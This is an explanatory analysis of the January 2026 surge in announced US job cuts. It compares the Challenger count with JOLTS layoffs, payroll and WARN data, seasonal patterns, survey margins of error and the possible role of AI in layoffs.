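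AI's direct effect on employment was probably small compared with these pressures. Finance chiefs didn't expect their AI investments to have much effect on headcount in 2026. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Duke study put planned AI-related cuts at only 0.4% of US jobs. At many companies, AI may have influenced which jobs to cut more than whether to cut any.

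### What happened later in 2026?

Announced cuts fell after January, and the total for January through November 2026 was 41% below the same months of 2025. Much of the difference came from the federal workforce reductions of 2025. Government cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, according to Blumenfeld, which implies they had been close to 300,000 the year before. Excluding government, announced cuts still fell by roughly 23%, and they fell in 21 of the 30 industries.

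The economy also grew faster than finance chiefs had predicted, at least from the summer. It expanded at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Corporate profits rose in both quarters. Brown said the third-quarter growth figure was revised up because of consumer spending and business investment in software and AI infrastructure.

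The labor market was harder to interpret. Payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment also fell, to 4%, its lowest level since January 2025. The November payroll figure is a first estimate, and the loss is small compared with the usual revisions. The government had just lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

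Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear if fewer people are looking for work. The US labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). With lower immigration, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it, but other analysts were alarmed. Wages had risen by 3% over the year, less than prices, which doesn't suggest that employers were competing very hard for scarce workers.

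The Federal Reserve was no longer trying to stimulate the economy. By early December 2026, investors and economists widely expected it to raise interest rates again because inflation was persistent and growth was strong.

However, a good year doesn't prove that employers had expected one. A company that cuts jobs because it fears a recession is pessimistic even if the recession never comes. A recession in 2026 also wouldn't have proved that UPS expected it, since UPS had other reasons for its cuts.

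Employers also announced the January cuts before the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's tariffs on 20 February and before the US military operation in Iran began on 28 February, so they couldn't have based their plans on either event. Reuters reported that finance chiefs' outlook had been improving, at least until the war started.

Executives' expectations can also be badly wrong. The Conference Board's confidence measure fell from 59 in February to 47 in May, when chief executives expected the economy to weaken further over the next six months, according to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026). Growth then nearly doubled in the third quarter, so it would be a misleading guide to what executives had expected in May.

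## Were the cuts normal for January?

Employers usually announce more job cuts in January than in December, but rarely as many as the 108,435 they announced in January 2026. That total was 75% above the average for the previous ten Januaries. The time of year probably accounts for between 8% and 26% of it, and helps explain why so many plans became public in the same week more than why the plans were so large.

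### Why employers announce cuts at the start of the year

Many companies budget by the calendar year, so their new budgets start in January. A department with 50 employees that gets only enough money to pay 45 has to cut five jobs. CBS News was referring to this kind of adjustment when it mentioned companies' financial targets.

School districts do something similar a month later. They tend to approve budgets and staffing in February, as Andy Challenger explained in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026). Education employers announced 5,417 cuts that month, up from 792 in January. The budget calendar determined the timing of the cuts, but he blamed their size on falling enrollment, lost federal funding and rising costs.

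Listed companies also report their fourth-quarter results early in the year, and they often present their plans at the same time. UPS, Amazon and Dow announced a total of about 50,500 cuts on three consecutive days at the end of January. If each had announced a week later, January's total would have been about 57,900, 7% below the ten-year average, and February's would have been about 98,800 instead of 48,307.

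Retailers often cut jobs in January because they know by then how much they sold over the holidays, and a bad season can lead them to close weak stores. In January 2017, Macy's said it would close 68 stores and cut 10,000 jobs, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2017 January Job Cut Report* (2017). In that report, John Challenger called a January surge in retail layoffs "the standard". Retailers announced more than 22,000 cuts in January of 2016, 2017 and 2019. In January 2026, when total announced cuts were the highest for any January in 17 years, retailers announced only 3,193, or 3% of the total.

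In its commentary on February 2024, CME Group called an increase in cuts fairly typical of the season because businesses that depend on cold weather start to reduce their payrolls before spring. This may explain cuts at businesses such as ski resorts, but transportation, technology and services companies announced the most cuts that month.

### Seasonal workers mostly don't appear in the count

Far more people leave payrolls in January because holiday work ends than because companies restructure, but employers seldom announce the end of holiday work. Restructuring eliminates jobs that a company would otherwise have kept filled, whereas a shop that hires 20 people until early January isn't eliminating any positions when they leave and has no reason to issue a press release.

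Retail payrolls fell by 454,300 from December 2025 to January 2026 before seasonal adjustment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is 142 jobs for every cut retailers announced. Payrolls at couriers and messengers fell by 197,400, presumably in large part because holiday delivery work had ended. UPS, by contrast, planned to spread its cuts over the whole year.

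The January pattern in the Challenger report must therefore come mainly from budgets, company results and store closings, rather than from employers letting holiday staff go.

### How January compares with December and February

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly reports make it possible to compare each January since 2016 with the months on either side.

| Year | Previous December | January | February | Change from December to January |
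|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23,622 | 75,114 | 61,599 | +218% |
| 2017 | 33,627 | 45,934 | 36,957 | +37% |
| 2018 | 32,423 | 44,653 | 35,369 | +38% |
| 2019 | 43,884 | 52,988 | 76,835 | +21% |
| 2020 | 32,843 | 67,735 | 56,660 | +106% |
| 2021 | 77,030 | 79,552 | 34,531 | +3% |
| 2022 | 19,052 | 19,064 | 15,245 | 0% |
| 2023 | 43,651 | 102,943 | 77,770 | +136% |
| 2024 | 34,817 | 82,307 | 84,638 | +136% |
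| 2025 | 38,792 | 49,795 | 172,017 | +28% |
| 2026 | 35,553 | 108,435 | 48,307 | +205% |

Announced cuts rose from December to January in all 11 years, although in 2022 they rose by only 12 jobs. In eight of those years, they were higher in January than in February. A rise in January is normal, but its size varies widely. The 205% increase in 2026 was far larger than the median of 37% for 2016 to 2025.

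But a jump that large had happened before. Announced cuts more than tripled in January 2016, partly because the previous month's total was the lowest in more than 15 years, according to *December Job Cuts Rose, but Yearly Total for 2016 Fell* (FloorDaily, 2017). Energy companies alone announced 20,103 cuts that January. The 55% fall in February 2026 was also similar to the 57% drop in February 2021 reported in *February Job Cuts Plummet to Lowest Level Since December 2019* (Ausick, 2021).

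Challenger, Gray & Christmas had also made the headline claim, the highest January job cuts since 2009, in its *January 2021 Job Cuts Report* (2021) and again in 2023 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2023). The January 2026 total was only 5% higher than the January 2023 total. The 2023 surge continued into February, but *Challenger Job Cuts Continue Surge But Remain At Odds With Jobless Claims* (Harrison, 2023) reported that it hadn't led to a matching rise in new claims for unemployment benefits.

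The quarterly figures go back much further. From 1989 to 2025, employers announced an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter, 14% more than the average of 181,479 for the other three. The gap is 17% without 2020, when the pandemic led to more than 1.2 million cuts in the second quarter, and 2025, when federal cuts inflated the first-quarter total.

The first quarter had the most job cuts in 17 of the 37 years, compared with about nine if the time of year made no difference. Andy Challenger has said that the first quarter generally brings many job cuts, but this tendency has many exceptions, and the fourth quarter had the most cuts in 13 years.

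The first quarter of 2026 was fairly ordinary overall. Employers announced 217,362 cuts, according to Blumenfeld, which is 5% above the long-run average. That average includes several recessions, so the median first quarter, with 170,615 cuts, is probably a better guide to a normal year. The 2026 figure was 27% above that median. The cuts were notably uneven across the quarter, with almost exactly half of them announced in January.

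### How the baseline changes the story

January 2026 can look like a catastrophe or an average month, depending on the comparison.

| Baseline | Announced cuts | January 2026 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35,553 | +205% |
| January 2025 | 49,795 | +118% |
| Monthly average, February to November 2026 | 58,408 | +86% |
| Average January, 2016 to 2025 | 62,009 | +75% |
| Monthly average of 2025 without DOGE's federal cuts | 76,052 | +43% |
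| Monthly average of 2025 | 100,531 | +8% |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | −29% |

The headlines reported the two largest increases, both measured from a low starting point. December 2025 had the fewest cuts since July 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026), but it ended the fourth quarter with the most cuts since 2008. Some employers may also wait until January to avoid announcing layoffs just before Christmas. Combining the two months removes the effect of any such delay. Employers announced 143,988 cuts in December and January combined, 44% above the ten-year average for the same two months. The combined figure was higher in both 2020–21 and 2022–23.

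January 2025 was also a weak baseline. Challenger, Gray & Christmas called the month "relatively quiet" in *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025), and added that major announcements had already come in the first days of February. If employers had announced some of those plans slightly earlier, the 118% increase would have been smaller. Comparing one January with another removes the usual seasonal effect, but not the effect of which week a few large employers choose for their announcements.

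The 2025 monthly average, by contrast, makes January 2026 look lower because it includes DOGE's 293,753 federal cuts. Without them, January's total was 43% above the average, which is high but not extraordinary. Two of the ten previous Januaries, 2016 and 2023, were further above the previous year's monthly average.

How unusual January 2026 looks depends on how many earlier Januaries it is compared with. Announced job cuts averaged 86,347 in Januaries since 1993, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2019), and including the years since then lowers the average to about 82,000. January 2026 was roughly 32% above that figure and 75% above the ten-year average. Some later months were also high. November 2026 was 59% above the average November from 2015 to 2025, according to Blumenfeld.

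Without UPS and Amazon, the January total is 62,435, almost identical to the ten-year average of 62,009. That average still includes large plans, such as the 10,000 cuts at Macy's, but employers other than UPS and Amazon don't seem to have announced a very unusual number of cuts for the time of year.

### How seasonal adjustment works

Government statisticians deal with recurring patterns through seasonal adjustment, which estimates the usual effect of the calendar and removes it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures for January 2026 show how much difference this can make:

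1. The unadjusted count fell from 159,363,000 jobs in December to 156,714,000 in January, a loss of 2,649,000.
2. Statisticians use earlier years to estimate how far each month usually is above or below the underlying level of employment. The published figures imply that December is normally about 0.5% above it and January about 1.2% below.
3. Removing these effects lowers the December figure to 158,497,000 and raises the January figure to 158,627,000.
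4. The difference between the adjusted figures is a gain of 130,000 jobs.

Payrolls shrank by 2.6 million in January, but they normally shrink by more that month. The seasonal adjustment is especially large in industries that depend on the holidays or the weather.

| Change from December 2025 to January 2026 | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| All payroll jobs | −2,649,000 | +130,000 |
| Retail | −454,300 | +1,200 |
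| Construction | −213,000 | +33,000 |
| Couriers and messengers | −197,400 | −2,400 |

The unemployment rate rose from 4.1% to 4.6% without seasonal adjustment, but fell from 4.4% to 4.3% with it.

The method can mislead when the holiday season itself is unusual. Suppose a department store normally hires 100 people for the holidays and lets them all go in January. This year it hires only 60, so after the adjustment it appears to have lost 40 jobs before Christmas. In January it lets those 60 people go, but the adjustment allows for a fall of 100, so the store appears to have added 40 jobs even though it hired no one.

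Samuel Tombs, chief US economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, told Wallace that claims for unemployment benefits were probably low in January 2026 because weak holiday hiring had left employers with fewer people than usual to lay off. The low claims therefore didn't mean that the labor market was recovering.

Other figures support his account of the holiday season. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers announced 400,451 planned hires in September and October 2025, 40% fewer than a year earlier. Companies announce much of their holiday hiring in those months. In the adjusted payroll figures, transportation and warehousing lost 58,900 jobs in November and retail lost 35,400 in December, as one would expect if employers had hired fewer holiday workers than usual.

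Tombs's point makes the January job-cut announcements harder to explain. After weak holiday hiring, fewer people should lose their jobs in January. Weak hiring should have almost no effect on the Challenger count, which mostly leaves out seasonal staff, and any effect would have lowered the total.

### How much can the calendar explain?

The Challenger totals aren't seasonally adjusted, but past totals allow a rough estimate of the seasonal effect. Employers announced an average of 58,408 cuts a month from February to November 2026, which serves as a rough baseline for that year outside January.

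The low estimate raises 58,408 by 14%, the long-run gap between the first quarter and the rest of the year, which adds about 8,500 cuts. The high estimate uses January alone. From 2016 to 2024, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, January's cuts were on average 48% higher than those of the other months. Raising 58,408 by 48% adds about 28,000 cuts. The time of year would then explain between 8% and 26% of the 108,435 cuts.

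This range is wide because the January pattern is erratic. Compared with the average of the months that followed, January's total was more than three times as high in 2021 and slightly lower in 2018. Any seasonal correction to the Challenger count is unreliable because a few large employers can distort its seasonal pattern, whereas no single employer can do much to the seasonal pattern of national payrolls.

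By these estimates, a normal January in 2026 would have had about 67,000 to 86,000 announced cuts. The actual total was 22,000 to 42,000 higher, a smaller number than the 46,000 cuts that UPS and Amazon announced together.

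## Did official labor data show the same surge?

Official labor data did not show the same surge. US employers laid off or fired about 1.66 million people in January 2026, after seasonal adjustment, compared with 1.74 million in January 2025. But most of the workers affected by the January announcements can't have left their jobs by the end of the month, and the official survey is too imprecise to detect a rise as small as the one in announced cuts. The notices that employers must file before mass layoffs did increase, though by less than the Challenger count.

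### The figures that came out first

The government had not yet published data on January layoffs when the debate about them began. On 5 February, the day Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its count, the government released the December figures from JOLTS, its monthly survey of job openings and turnover. Job openings had fallen by 386,000 to 6.5 million, and layoffs and discharges were little changed at 1.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). OPB reported the openings and the job cuts in the same article, although the openings were for December and the cuts were for January.

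The December figures suggested that the labor market was slowly weakening. Econoday's *Last Week in Review* judged the combination of falling job openings and the unemployment rate still healthy, but starting to move away from the previous year's stable conditions. It also noted that the payroll company ADP had lowered its estimate of average monthly private job growth in 2025 from 55,000 to 33,000.

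Initial claims for unemployment benefits, which were more recent, had risen since early December to a seasonally adjusted 231,000 in the last week of January, Raw Story reported. At that rate, about a million people a month would apply for benefits, roughly nine times the number of job cuts in the Challenger report.

The largest announcements can't explain much of the rise in claims. UPS, Amazon and Dow announced their plans on 27, 28 and 29 January, and few of the affected workers can have left by the end of that week. UPS's attrition and buyouts should produce few claims even later in the year, because people who quit or retire generally can't claim unemployment benefits.

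Weather may have raised the number of jobless claims. Major winter storms and severe cold hit large parts of the country in January, mostly in the second half of the month. Construction workers can claim benefits when a storm closes their site for two weeks, even though they still have jobs to return to. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics had pointed to an effect that lowered claims, which was that employers that had hired few holiday workers had fewer to let go. With both effects present, a change of a few thousand claims in one week is very weak evidence about layoffs.

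The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 11 February that payroll employment rose by 130,000 in January and that the unemployment rate was 4.3%. Health care employers announced plans to cut 17,107 jobs in January, their most since April 2020, yet health care added 82,000 jobs that month, including 18,000 at hospitals. The planned cuts are few compared with the number of people who start and leave health care jobs every month.

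Health care and social assistance accounted for 123,500 of the 130,000 jobs added in January 2026, so all other employers combined added only about 6,500. The federal government lost 34,000 jobs, partly because employees who had accepted a resignation offer in 2025 were leaving the payroll. Their departures appear in the January employment figures, but Challenger had counted the DOGE cuts in 2025.

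The jobs report also covered too early a period to test the Challenger count. It covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, about two weeks before UPS, Amazon and Dow announced roughly 50,500 cuts. Even immediate dismissals would not have changed the January payroll figure.

The household survey, which the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, also covers the middle of the month. It found 2.16 million people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks, 134,000 fewer than in December and 137,000 fewer than a year earlier. A wave of layoffs around New Year would normally have raised that number. But the number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks was 386,000 higher than a year earlier. Unemployed people were having trouble finding jobs, but there was no sign that unusually many had just lost one. Bad weather made it harder to reach households that month,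 and the response rate fell to 64.3%, so these figures are somewhat less reliable than usual.

### The 2025 revision

In the jobs report, the Bureau also lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. Each year the Bureau replaces its survey-based estimate of employment in March with a nearly complete count from employers' unemployment insurance tax records. This time the count showed 898,000 fewer jobs in March 2025, after seasonal adjustment, than the Bureau had estimated. Without seasonal adjustment, the correction was 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years.

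Annual JOLTS figures, which the Bureau published a month later, show that the labor market weakened in 2025. Employers hired 63.0 million people, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024. They laid off or fired 21.2 million, an increase of 1.2 million, or about 6%. Another 38.0 million quit, 1.3 million fewer than the year before, probably because other jobs were harder to find.

Official data show that more Americans were losing their jobs by early 2026 than in 2024, but the increase had built up over the year before January rather than during that month.

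### The January layoff figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first official estimate of January layoffs on 13 March, five weeks after the Challenger report. It estimated that employers had laid off or fired a seasonally adjusted 1.631 million people, or 1.0% of all employees. That was fewer than in December (1.666 million) or January 2025 (1.738 million).

The unadjusted figures are a better match for the Challenger count, which isn't seasonally adjusted either. Unadjusted layoffs fell from 2.245 million in January 2025 to 2.132 million in January 2026. The 108,435 announced cuts were equal in number to about 5% of the January 2026 layoffs, though most of those cuts were still to come.

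Economists at Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) took the release as a sign that the labor market was starting 2026 much as it had ended 2025, with little hiring and few layoffs.

The Bureau revised the January figures on 31 March, when it had received more responses from employers.

| Layoffs and discharges, not seasonally adjusted | January 2025 | January 2026, first estimate | January 2026, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
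| All employers | 2,245,000 | 2,132,000 | 2,167,000 |
| Retail | 313,000 | 218,000 | 211,000 |
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities | 315,000 | 376,000 | 382,000 |
| Information | 39,000 | 58,000 | 71,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | 179,000 | 190,000 | 170,000 |
| Private workplaces with 5,000 or more employees | 34,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The seasonally adjusted total rose to 1.660 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and was unchanged in the 5 May release. It may still change, because the Bureau revises five years of JOLTS data each time it publishes January estimates.

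The Bureau's annual revision also raised adjusted layoffs for January 2025, the comparison month, from 1.674 million to 1.738 million. Compared with the older figure, layoffs in January 2026 were almost unchanged, so it is safer to say that layoffs didn't rise than that they fell.

Retail accounts for the entire fall in the unadjusted total. On the revised figures, retailers laid off about 102,000 fewer people than in January 2025. JOLTS counts the end of a seasonal job as a layoff, so weak holiday hiring is a likely reason for the drop. Outside retail, layoffs rose by about 24,000, or 1%.

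Layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities rose by 67,000 in January. Transportation also had the most cuts of any industry in the Challenger report, but UPS announced its plan only four days before the end of the month, so the plan can't have caused an increase of that size in January.

Holiday delivery work is a more likely cause. After seasonal adjustment, layoffs in this group of industries jumped from 107,000 in November to 177,000 in December. Hiring also jumped in December, from 246,000 to 341,000. Both numbers would rise if delivery companies took on many people late in the season and let them go soon afterward. Adjusted layoffs then fell to 123,000 in January, the same month that Challenger counted 31,243 transportation cuts, mostly at UPS.

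The increase in layoffs in the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies, is harder to dismiss. They rose from 39,000 to 71,000, but the industry is small and accounted for only about 3% of all layoffs in January.

### Why announced cuts and official layoffs differ

Part of the difference is timing. Suppose an Amazon employee learned on 28 January that her job was being cut. If she spent the 90 days Amazon allowed looking for another job inside the company and didn't find one, she would leave in late April. The Challenger report would count her as one cut in January, and JOLTS would count her as one layoff in April. If she found another job at the same site, JOLTS wouldn't count her at all.

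JOLTS also doesn't count buyouts as layoffs. It counts people who leave voluntarily as quits and people who retire as "other separations", so a UPS driver who takes a buyout would probably fall into one of these two groups. Attrition is even harder to see in the data, because the people who leave would have left anyway.

UPS's plan to cut 30,000 positions shows how a large announcement can barely appear in official layoff data. About 7,500 drivers accepted the company's buyout. If UPS eliminated another 15,000 positions through attrition and the remaining 7,500 through dismissals, and spread all the cuts evenly over the 12 months after the announcement, it would dismiss 625 people a month.

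| How the plan would appear | January 2026 | Each of the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts in the Challenger report | 30,000 | 0 |
| Layoffs in JOLTS | 0 | 625 |
| Buyouts, as quits or retirements in JOLTS | 0 | 625 |
| Departing workers whom UPS doesn't replace | 0 | 1,250 |

The 625 dismissals would raise the country's monthly layoffs by about 0.03%. Not replacing 1,250 departing workers a month would reduce UPS's hiring by that number, but it wouldn't raise any count of departures.

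A count of all departures should include the buyouts. In January 2026, 152,000 fewer people left their jobs for any reason than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total separations estimated rate and level changes* (2026). In transportation, warehousing and utilities, the first estimates show 61,000 more layoffs but 42,000 fewer quits. Total departures there rose by 19,000, which was not statistically significant.

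The two counts also cover different jobs. JOLTS includes all layoffs in the 50 states and Washington, DC, whether or not the employer announced them, as well as firings for poor work. It excludes jobs abroad, while the 16,000 cuts Challenger recorded for Amazon were worldwide.

Most layoffs never make the news, because they happen at small workplaces. Revised figures show that workplaces with fewer than 250 employees accounted for 72% of private-sector layoffs in January, while those with 5,000 or more accounted for 1%. A restaurant that closes and dismisses 20 people doesn't issue a press release, but thousands of layoffs that size can easily eliminate more jobs than one at Amazon.

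Layoffs at the largest workplaces fell from 34,000 to 22,000, but this is weak evidence that large companies were laying off fewer people. The Bureau sorts these figures by the size of the establishment, usually a single location, and not by the size of the company. If UPS dismissed 50 people at a depot with 400 employees, the Bureau would count them in the group for workplaces with 250 to 999. Large companies made most of the large announcements in the Challenger report, so the fall contradicts the report less directly than it seems to.

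### How large a surge could the survey have missed?

JOLTS samples about 21,000 workplaces, so its estimates differ from the true values by chance. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this sampling error. An estimate has a 90% chance of being within 1.645 standard errors of the true value, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of JOLTS Estimates*.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a standard error for layoffs in each US region: roughly 35,000 for the Northeast, 52,000 for the South, 38,000 for the Midwest and 42,000 for the West. If the four errors are independent, the national standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 84,000. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of error of about 138,000. The revised estimate for January was 2.167 million layoffs, so the true number was probably between 2.03 million and 2.31 million.

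This margin is larger than the entire Challenger total of 108,435. Comparing two months is even less precise, because both estimates have a margin of error. A monthly change in seasonally adjusted layoffs had to be at least 237,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). The first estimate was that layoffs fell by 35,000 from December to January.

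The smallest year-over-year change the survey could detect was 219,000, according to the table that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for February 2026. The threshold was the same in September, so it very likely applied to January as well. Announced cuts had risen by 58,640 over the year. Even if employers had carried out all of those additional cuts in January by laying off people in the United States, the increase would have been only about a quarter of that threshold.

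The survey can still rule out a large surge in overall layoffs. On the revised figures, layoffs were 78,000 lower than in January 2025, with a margin of error of 219,000 in either direction, so the true change was probably between a fall of 297,000 and a rise of 141,000. Even a rise of 141,000 would be only about 6%, compared with a 118% rise in announced cuts.

Smaller changes can be statistically significant in a single industry. In transportation, warehousing and utilities, the threshold for the annual comparison was 34,000 layoffs, so January's increase of 67,000 was very unlikely to be chance. The jump in December was also significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But even if UPS had dismissed all 30,000 people in January, those layoffs alone would have fallen just short of the industry's threshold, and they would have raised the country's total layoffs by 1.4%.

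Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put December's adjusted layoffs at 1.762 million and later lowered the figure by 96,000. In the autumn it raised its August 2026 estimate by 127,000, more than all the job cuts employers announced in January.

The payroll survey is much larger than JOLTS, but it couldn't have shown whether layoffs surged either. Its monthly change in employment has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so even if 108,435 people had lost their jobs in early January and nobody had replaced them, the loss would have been within the survey's normal range of error.

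### WARN notices

WARN notices are closer to the Challenger count than JOLTS is, because they cover future layoffs at fairly large employers. Employers filed 515 notices in January 2026, affecting about 47,462 workers, according to *US Layoffs — January 2026* (2026), a page from WARN Firehose, a private service that tracks the filings. That was 58% more workers than in January 2025, which implies an increase of about 17,400.

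The increase in WARN notices is the best evidence that at least part of the increase in the Challenger report was real and not just the result of companies publicizing their plans. Employers file WARN notices because the law requires it, and they have little reason to exaggerate. In percentage terms, WARN notices rose about half as much as announced cuts.

The figure also has weaknesses. The filings came from 38 states and territories, and the law exempts small employers and many small layoffs. A private tracker may also collect more of the filings each year, which would make notices appear to rise even if employers filed no more than before.

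Comparing states shows how much of the Challenger count depends on where companies have their headquarters.

| State | Announced cuts in the Challenger report | Workers in WARN notices |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 31,415 | 1,810 |
| Michigan | 19,714 | 1,577 |

UPS, based in Georgia, and Dow, based in Michigan, probably account for part of the gap. UPS also doesn't have to file a notice when a driver takes a buyout or when it leaves an empty job unfilled.

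*Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a paper by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that when WARN notices cover more workers, unemployment claims and the unemployment rate tend to rise afterward and private employment tends to weaken. The relationship was strongest one and two months ahead, as one would expect with 60 days' notice. But 17,400 additional workers are too few to visibly change a national total of about two million layoffs a month.

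### Did the layoffs come later?

A worker who received 60 days' notice in late January would have left in late March. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, layoffs rose that month to a seasonally adjusted 1.867 million, 272,000 more than in March 2025. Layoffs at the largest workplaces rose from 18,000 in February to 42,000 in March, and the Bureau reported that their layoff rate had increased.

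At first sight this looks like the January announcements turning into layoffs. The timing and the size of the workplaces both fit. The largest increase was in professional and business services, where layoffs rose by 99,000 in a month. That sector includes many corporate head offices, where plans like Amazon's would take effect.

The evidence for a surge is weaker than it looks, though. Total layoffs rose by 153,000 over the month, less than the 237,000 threshold in a Bureau of Labor Statistics table. The rise in professional and business services was also below its threshold of 115,000. Comparing with March 2025 exaggerates the annual increase, because that month had the fewest layoffs of the year. In transportation, warehousing and utilities, layoffs were only 6,000 higher than a year earlier.

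Adding up the whole quarter removes most of the timing problem. Employers laid off 5.24 million people from January through March 2026, compared with 5.20 million in the same months of 2025, an increase of less than 1%. Some of the January plans probably led to layoffs in March, but not enough to make the quarter's total unusual.

Over six months, announced cuts and official layoffs moved together only loosely.

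| Month | Announced cuts | Layoffs and discharges, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 1,891,000 |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 1,660,000 |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 1,666,000 |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 1,660,000 |
| February 2026 | 48,307 | 1,714,000 |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 1,867,000 |

October had the most announced cuts and the most layoffs. But from December to January, announced cuts tripled while layoffs stayed the same. In March, employers announced fewer cuts than in January, but layoffs were the second highest of the six months.

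On a three-month average like Moeller's, January wasn't a warning. The average fell from about 86,600 announced cuts a month for October through December 2025 to about 71,800 for November through January, because October dropped out.

Layoffs didn't keep rising after March. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 223,000 fewer layoffs in September 2026 than a year earlier, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant.

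### Layoffs without a stated reason

Official data can show whether layoffs surged but not what caused them. In the JOLTS survey, employers report how many people quit, how many they laid off or fired, and how many left for other reasons, such as retirement. They don't report why they laid people off, so the survey can't separate layoffs caused by AI from those caused by contract loss or a weak economy.

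The absence of a surge doesn't favor either side of the debate about AI. Suppose AI led employers to lay off 20,000 people in January while 20,000 fewer retail workers than usual lost holiday jobs. Total layoffs would be unchanged, and someone looking only at the total would wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. The effect of economic pessimism could also go unnoticed, because a company that is worried about the coming year may stop hiring before it lays anyone off.

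Employers hired 5.35 million people in January, about 100,000 more than a year earlier. In February the number fell by nearly half a million, and the hiring rate dropped to 3.1%, the lowest since April 2020. The rate recovered to 3.5% in March, so February may have been a poor month rather than the start of a trend. JOLTS doesn't record why employers hired less in February.

The information industry is the most obvious place to look for AI's effect, because it includes software companies. Its seasonally adjusted layoffs rose 55%, from 109,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 169,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of those employers may have replaced programmers with AI or cut staff to pay for data centers. Others may have hired too many people during the pandemic, lost advertising revenue or merged with a competitor. JOLTS doesn't record the reason for a layoff, so a programmer replaced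 by AI and a camera operator whose studio closed would both be counted simply as layoffs in information.
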